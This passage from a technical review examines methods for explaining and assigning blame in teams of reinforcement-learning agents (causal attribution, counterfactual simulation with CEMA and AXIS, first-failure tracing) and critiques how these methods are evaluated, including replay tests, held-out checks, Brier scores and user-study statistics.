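Clearing the debris would have raised the score by 10. The method first changes only the later actions, which adds 2, and then the debris, which adds the other 8. So 2 points pass through the agents and 8 through the environment. In the paper's terms:

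total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

The last term is the change in the score if the debris came back while the team acted as if it were gone. Here it is 2 − 10 = −8, so subtracting it adds 8.

The split depends on the order of the two changes. Changing the debris first would assign 3 points to the environment and 7 to the agents. Half of the total effect in this example occurs only when both change, and the formula assigns all of that half to the environment. An investigator should report the splits for both orders if they differ this much.

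The main example in the 2024 paper is a simulated hospital where a clinician reviews treatments recommended by an AI system. In one failed case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. The method attributes 54.4% of this effect to the patient's condition and 45.6% to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. It then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI. The paper suggests that the clinician deserves only 73.5% of the blame if they could not have predicted the AI's reactions.

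The method can also give an influential agent no credit. In a grid world, a language-model planner tells two robots which objects to fetch and where to take them. When Triantafyllou and colleagues forced one robot to pick up a different object, the planner sent it to a different destination. The method still gave the planner no credit, because its instructions do not change the environment directly. Someone investigating a bad instruction would need another measure.

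The 2024 method assumes that the agents' policies depend on the full state. It also needs a log of the states and another untestable assumption about noise. Local logs can't provide the percentages, but they can sometimes rule out a path. An investigator can edit a teammate's logged observations to show what robot 1's alternative action might have produced, then run the teammate's policy on the edited observations. If the policy's action probabilities never change, no effect passes through that teammate.

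### Rolling back and resimulating

Building a full causal model is a lot of work. CEMA, which Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, needs only a simulator that can continue from an earlier moment. It explains one agent's decision, such as a self-driving car's lane change:

1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the decision.
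2. It simulates 100 possible continuations, in which the other cars may have different goals and take different routes.
3. It records in which continuations the car changed lanes, and finds which events best predict this.

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, ranks the events. To assess the car's own aims, CEMA compares average rewards with and without the lane change. In one scene, its explanation was that changing lanes would shorten the trip and that the car in front was slower and braking.

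The causes CEMA selected agreed with expert explanations in four driving scenes, and the most important ones stayed the same when the researchers expanded one scene to 20 vehicles with 180 features. In a study with 200 people, CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as the best-rated explanations written by other participants. Participants trusted autonomous vehicles slightly more after reading explanations, but this does not show that the explanations were accurate.

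Prediction is weaker evidence of causation than the method's name implies. Part of the analysis covers the period during and after the lane change, when other drivers may be reacting to it. If a car behind brakes whenever the first car changes lanes, the braking predicts the lane change even though the lane change caused it. To check a suspected cause, an investigator can force that one event in the simulator and see whether the decision changes.

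The successor, AXIS, allows this kind of intervention (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). A language model queries the simulator to remove a vehicle, add one or make one act differently. It then drafts an explanation from the result and can query the simulator again, for up to ten rounds.

Tests of AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenes gave mixed results. The correctness of explanations rose for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. AXIS's explanations improved predictions of a vehicle's goal for four models, but predictions of its next action improved for two and got worse for three. Another language model did all the scoring, and no people took part. Gyevnár and colleagues also reported AXIS's best round in each case, which they picked using the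 same correctness and preference scores. The baseline had a single attempt, so some of the gain in correctness may come from this selection.

Both methods need a simulator that can restart the whole team from an earlier moment. CEMA's definition allows for an agent that sees only part of the scene, so an investigator could in principle start from one robot's log and use the simulator to estimate the rest. CEMA's tests did not cover this case, because the car could observe the other vehicles' states, though not their goals. With logs and policies but no simulator, an investigator can still edit one robot's history and see whether its decision changes, but cannot see what would have followed.

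### Tracing a failure to the first agent

When one agent's failure spreads to others, the first visible problem may be far from the source. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method for finding the first agent to fail.

The first stage measures how fragile each agent's policy is. Let a* be the action that agent i currently prefers, and define the cost Jᵢ(o) = −log πᵢ(a* | o), which is low when the agent is confident. The method changes the observation o by a small amount η and calculates

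Lᵢ = Jᵢ(o + η) − Jᵢ(o) − ∇Jᵢ(o) · η

L is the difference between the new cost and the cost that the current slope predicts. Suppose a robot turns left with probability 0.90, which gives a cost of 0.105, and the slope predicts a cost of 0.12 after the change. If the probability drops to 0.60, the new cost is 0.511, so L is 0.511 − 0.12, or about 0.39. The method flags an agent when L goes far outside its range in normal runs, and the first agent flagged is the suspected cause.

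The second stage uses a centralised critic, Qᵢ, to check whether a teammate triggered the problem in the suspect, agent i. Let g be the gradient of −Qᵢ with respect to teammate j's action, and H the matrix of second derivatives. If gᵀHg is positive, the harm to agent i accelerates as j's action moves in the damaging direction. The method adds up each teammate's unusual fragility over the recent steps where this holds, moves to the teammate with the highest total, and repeats until it finds no further source.

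In one run, Shefin and colleagues disrupted agent 3 from steps 5 to 8, but the first stage flagged agent 1 at step 7. The second stage traced the failure back to agent 3. The table shows how often the method found the right agent in two simulated worlds, a navigation task and a StarCraft II battle. Among cases where the first stage wrongly flagged a downstream agent, "Corrected" is the share that the second stage fixed.

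| World and training algorithm | First stage alone | Corrected | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Navigation, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Navigation, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Navigation, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents, MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents, HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

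The first stage accounts for most of the method's accuracy. In StarCraft with MADDPG, correcting 70.8% of the errors left after that stage would have raised accuracy to about 95%, but it reached only 88.2%. Either the second stage overturned some correct results, or many of the errors were of another kind.

The links between agents are less certain than the identity of the first agent. Shefin and colleagues tested these links by making an agent take a harmful action, either when the critic indicated that it had a strong, growing influence on a teammate or when the critic did not. In navigation, the teammate stayed unstable for longer when the critic had indicated this influence in 71% to 82% of comparisons. In StarCraft, the figure was 55% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

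All the failures were deliberate attacks on a single agent, so the accuracy may not carry over to ordinary faults. The first stage could miss a robot that follows a stable policy into a dead end. The method also assumes that each run has only one original failure.

The second stage can be used even if a team's training produced no suitable critic. HATRPO learns only the value of states, so Shefin and colleagues froze the policies, recorded new runs and fitted a critic to those runs. The same should work for teams trained with SEAC or IA2C, as long as someone can record all the agents' states, actions and rewards together. A critic given the state but not the agents' histories may still be wrong, as in the tiger problem.

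The first stage needs only each robot's policy and observations, plus logs of normal runs for comparison. But choosing the earliest flag requires a common clock, which the simulators had. Without one, the investigator can still use joint tasks to order some of the flags. Suppose robots 2 and 4 do C together, and the method flags robot 2 before C, robot 4 after C, and robot 3 before B. Robot 2's problem came before robot 4's, so robot 4's was not the first. The investigator can't tell from the logs whether robot 2's or robot 3's was first, and should name both robots.

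## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

A tester has to measure faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation is true of the agents, separately from usefulness, meaning whether it helps a person do something. The warehouse answer with 153 conditions is true but no use to anyone, while the claim that a ground robot turned left because a drone it could not see had found the victim is easy to use but false.

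Neither measure can replace the other. In experiments with image models, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that an explanation's fidelity could not be inferred from how plausible it looked. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explaining single agents, warns that relying too much on human judges may reward persuasiveness, because people favour simple explanations.

### Replaying an explanation as a strategy

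Wai and colleagues tested the faithfulness of MEASE by having agents carry out its explanation. In the simpler StarCraft scenario, four tanks followed the extracted plan instead of their trained policies, in ten batches of 1,000 battles. The plan won 93.2% of battles, and the original policies won 93.7%. (The abstract describes this as 93% of the original performance, but 93.2 is over 99% of 93.7.)

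They then altered the plan. Changing one direction in the step where the tanks spread out lowered the win rate to 88.1%, and a change at a later step lowered it to 69.9%. Removing the spreading step lowered it to 19.8%. The plan therefore contains enough to win, and at least one of its steps is essential to its success. Few other explanations of teams have passed such a concrete test.

However, the test does not show that the trained agents win in the way the explanation describes. Suppose a team can reach a victim by a left or right corridor of equal length. The agents always go right, but the explanation is that they go left. Replaying the explanation would still give a perfect score, as would replaying a good plan by a human player who had never watched the agents.

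The choice of scenario also makes the test easier. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained StarCraft teams that received only the time step and each agent's identity. These teams won as often as teams with normal observations on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy on only four. Wai and colleagues used different StarCraft scenarios, but they rate the randomness of theirs as "low". A fixed list of moves can win in a scenario with little randomness even if it leaves out how the agents respond to what they see. Replaying a plan in Balance, where object positions are random, would be a harder test, but the published replay results cover only the StarCraft scenario.

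A tester can partly address this problem by comparing actions as well as results. *ReShap* (2026), which fits readable models to trained policies, reports both the return and the share of decisions on which the two agree. In the corridor example, the actions at the junction would differ even though the returns matched.

An explanation's agreement with a policy should be compared with the agreement achieved by always predicting the policy's most common action. For a robot that waits 90% of the time, this baseline is 90%. In two of the Atari games that *ReShap* covers, the recorded runs of one policy contained only a single action, so a rule that always predicts that action would agree with the policy every time and explain nothing.

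### Checking "must" and "may" on held-out runs

Replay does not suit the answers that Boggess and colleagues produced in 2026, because "A must come before C" is not a plan that robots can carry out. It is a claim about other runs, so the natural test is to check it on runs that the explainer has not used:

1. Freeze the policies and record 300 runs in the simulator, including its step counter.
2. Delete the counter from 100 of the runs and build the explanation from those, as if they were field logs.
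3. Keep the counter in the other 200 runs, which serve as the answer key.
4. For each "must", count the held-out runs in which the queried agents did the task but the condition did not come first.
5. For each "may", count how often the condition came first.

The engineer has to hold out whole runs rather than individual steps, because steps from the same run are too alike to count as new evidence. The engineer should also choose the features and filters before looking at the held-out runs.

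Small error rates add up in a long answer. If an answer contains nine "must" conditions, and each independently has exceptions in 1% of runs, about 8.6% of runs will break at least one. The tester should therefore report the error rate for the whole answer as well as for each condition.

An explanation that says "must" may pass the test and still describe only what the policies usually do, so the tester should also remove A from the map. Winikoff and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which checks that the behaviour changes when the stated reasons change.

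No single run can refute a "may", so an explainer who attaches "may" to everything will never be wrong. The held-out runs can still separate good uses of the word from bad ones:

| How often B came before C in the held-out runs | Verdict on "B may need to be completed first" |
|---|---|
| Always | Too weak, because the order was regular and the logs hid it |
| Sometimes | Correct, but a percentage would be more useful |
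| Never | False alarm |

The tester should also look for omissions, meaning tasks that always came first in the held-out runs but do not appear in the answer.

Testers can compare methods by turning each statement into a probability p that B comes before C. The Brier score is the average of (p − x)², where x is 1 if B came first and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If B comes first in 90% of runs, "must", read as p = 1, scores 0.10, "may", read as p = 0.5, scores 0.25, and a stated frequency of 90% scores 0.09. The false "must" scores better than the true "may" because it is right in most runs. If a wrong "must" could send a person into a burning corridor, the tester should give that error more weight.

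### Measuring what people learn

To test whether an explanation is useful, the tester has to decide who will read it and what they will do with it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses, debugging and teamwork. A developer who understands an agent should be able to predict its next action or its goal, or find a change to the situation that would alter its decision. For a person who works alongside agents, an explanation should help them complete more of the task and get in the agents' way less often. Gyevnar and Towers object to studies that call an explanation successful only because people gave it high ratings.

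Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for that objection in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals, one of which was to lose lives as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

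| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the most influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions almost as highly as their understanding of the videos, but their answers based on the descriptions were barely better than chance. When they felt "very confident" about one of those answers, they were right 20.8% of the time.

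To test whether an explanation is useful, researchers should ask people questions whose correct answers come from the agents' actual behaviour, record people's confidence, and include a group that gets no explanation. Without that group, a comparison of two explanations can't show whether the worse one helps a little or does harm.

A more direct test is whether an explanation helps developers repair a broken agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a language-model coding agent receives a deliberately damaged agent and an explanation method. The repaired agent's reward is the method's score. In a control version, the coding agent gets no explanation. The researchers have published the design but no results yet. They chose the control partly because earlier studies were discouraging. In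 one, no explanation method helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than it could without an explanation.

Tests of explanations in human-agent teamwork have had mixed results. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) suggests that explanations may help people adapt to an agent more than they help with the immediate task. Participants' feedback also pointed to a problem with the agent's announced intentions. The agent could change them a step later, so an accurate statement could still be useless for planning. This problem also matters for robots.

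### What the user studies found

Four papers on explaining teams of agents include user studies, and two of them report two comparisons each. In all the studies by Boggess and colleagues, each participant answered questions using both kinds of explanation being compared, in an order that varied between groups, and earned a bonus for correct answers. Participants then rated the explanations on seven qualities, such as completeness and trust.

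| Study | People | New explanation | Compared with | Correct answers | Qualities rated significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, summaries | 116 | Task chart | Animation of the same path | 1.8 against 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| 2022, queries | 116 | Answers with relevance filters | Answers without filters | 5.2 against 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| 2023, task sequences | 88 | Reasons for every failure | Reason for the first failure | 3.1 against 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
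| 2026, summaries | 20 | Task table and ordering rules | Separate graph for each agent | 4.25 against 3.1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| 2026, queries | 21 | Answers with "must" and "may" | Merged single-agent answers | Effect sizes 2.16 to 2.96 | 7 of 7 |
| MEASE, 2026 | 31 | Video with explanation | Video alone | Not measured | No comparison reported |

In the 2026 query study, participants answered two questions of each type for each method, using a search-and-rescue map with four robots and four tasks. An effect size is the average gain divided by the spread of individual gains, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The effect size was 2.16 for "when" questions, 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". Boggess and colleagues show the average scores only in a chart, but if each answer counts as either right or wrong, these effect sizes imply that the average participant gained at least 0.8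 correct answers out of two for each question type. The "may" conditions did not make people slower.

The MEASE study collected participants' ratings but did not measure their understanding. Wai and colleagues showed participants ten battles, each first without and then with an explanation, and asked for ratings each time. Median ratings with the explanation were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. The paper does not report the ratings for the first viewing, and participants had always seen the battle once before they saw it with the explanation. One item asked whether the explanation "contains accurate information". Participants could compare the explanation with the video, but they could not tell whether it was true of the policies.

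### Baselines that could not give the right answer

Boggess and colleagues built most of their baselines by adapting methods for single agents, because they knew of no method besides their own that explained decentralised teams. But some of these baselines lacked the information needed to answer the questions.

The clearest case is the 2023 study, where half of the questions involved plans with several failures but the baseline explained only the first failure. Boggess and colleagues state that participants could not answer the paper's sample question correctly from the baseline explanation. Participants given the baseline averaged 0.6 correct answers out of 4, below the 1.3 expected from picking at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure". A count of correct answers cannot show whether the explanations misled participants or whether they sensibly chose "not sure" and got no credit.

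The 2026 query study has a similar problem. In the sample "why not" question, participants had to predict whether robot 3 would rescue the victim on a second map, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The baseline cannot mark anything as uncertain, so it gives readers no reason to choose "maybe". In the sample "what" question, participants had to select every task that "could occur" next. The new method's answer listed two certain tasks and one possible one, the fire. A baseline that lists only certain tasks gives readers no reason to select the fire. Boggess and colleagues do not report how many questions had an uncertain correct answer, so how much of the gain comes from this mismatch is unknown.

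The method is meant to mark uncertainty, so there is some justification for rating a baseline lower if it cannot do this. However, an engineer could add one sentence to every baseline answer: "The order of tasks by different robots is unknown." If that sentence closed most of the gap, the diagrams behind the new answers would be adding little.

The answer key may also have been based on the explanations rather than on what the robots did. Many of the 2022 questions are about what follows from the explanation, such as "Based on the explanation, does robot III rescue victim A in the above map?" A participant can answer by applying the rule in the explanation to the map. If the rule were false and the researchers had marked answers by it, a careful reader would still get full marks. None of the three papers by Boggess and colleagues describes checking the answers against separate runs. Their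 studies therefore provide good evidence that people can read and apply the explanations, but much weaker evidence that people can predict what the robots will do.

### Small samples and generous statistics

Boggess and colleagues recruited all their participants through university mailing lists. The average age was 22.6 in the 2026 summary study and 24 in the query study. But the explanations are intended for operators in the field, who may have less time to read them.

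The improvements in correct answers are too large to be due to chance. The statistics that Boggess and colleagues reported in 2022 exaggerate the certainty because they treat every answer as independent, although each person gave several. For the summary questions, they use 462 degrees of freedom, whereas a paired test on 116 people would have 115. But even with the least favourable assumption about how each person's two scores were related, the reported averages and standard deviations give a t-value of about 9.7, far above the usual significance threshold of about 2.

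The ratings are weaker evidence. In the 2026 summary study, they differed significantly on only one of seven qualities, completeness (p ≤ 0.04). If the two summaries were equally good, seven independent tests would still have about a 30% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The 2022 summary study also found a difference only in completeness, which makes pure chance less likely. But in 2026, Boggess and colleagues told participants their scores before asking for ratings, so people who had just learned that they did better with one summary had a reason to rate it as more complete.

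The lack of a difference in the other six ratings also does not show that the summaries were equally good. With 20 people, a study of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.66 standard deviations.

Boggess and colleagues (2023) report four significant ratings, but two are doubtful. They give a Z-value of −1.6 for both understanding and detail, which normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, not the 0.05 and 0.01 they report.

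### The missing comparison with a centralised method

The 2026 paper compares its method with adapted single-agent methods, but not with the centralised method that the same researchers published in 2022. The simulator that ran the SEAC teams could have kept a joint record, so a comparison with the centralised method was possible. Without it, an engineer cannot tell how much a team loses by having no shared clock, or whether installing one would be worth the money.

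The experiment would start with one set of frozen policies and one set of runs. Each run would be saved twice, once as a joint record and once as separate logs without the step counter. Both methods would use the same features, namely which robots have completed which tasks, and present their results in the same layout. Participants would work under five conditions:

| Condition | Input | Treatment of unknown order |
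|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Map only | None |
| 2022 method | Joint record | Nothing is unknown |
| 2022 method, misaligned | Separate logs, lined up by position | Hidden |
| 2026 method | Separate logs | "May" |
| Merged single-agent answers | Separate logs | One general warning |

Comparing the 2022 method with a joint record to the 2026 method would show how much is lost without a clock. Comparing the 2026 method with the misaligned version would show whether treating the order as unknown is better than guessing it. The last row includes the extra sentence missing from the original baseline, so it would show what the diagrams add.

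The first stage needs no participants. For every pair of tasks, each method's output is converted into a probability that one task comes before the other, and Brier scores on held-out runs show which method predicts the team's task order best. The comparison should cover at least three of the test worlds. In pressure plate, the doors force an order that both methods should find. In the warehouse, where requests are random, a joint record may hardly improve predictions. The methods would probably differ most in search and rescue, which lies between these two cases.

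In the second stage, participants would estimate probabilities for new runs, such as the chance that robots 2 and 4 will finish C before anyone finishes B. Answering "maybe" would no longer give an unfair advantage, because a reader of any explanation could answer 50%. Their estimates would be scored against the held-out runs using the same Brier score. Participants would also make a decision, such as whether to clear the obstacle by hand or leave it to the robots, and the simulator would run the rest of the mission.

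Each person would see all five conditions, with different maps and in rotating order. With about 120 people, each of the three main comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, after correcting for making three tests. At least some should be people who direct rescue teams or run warehouses.
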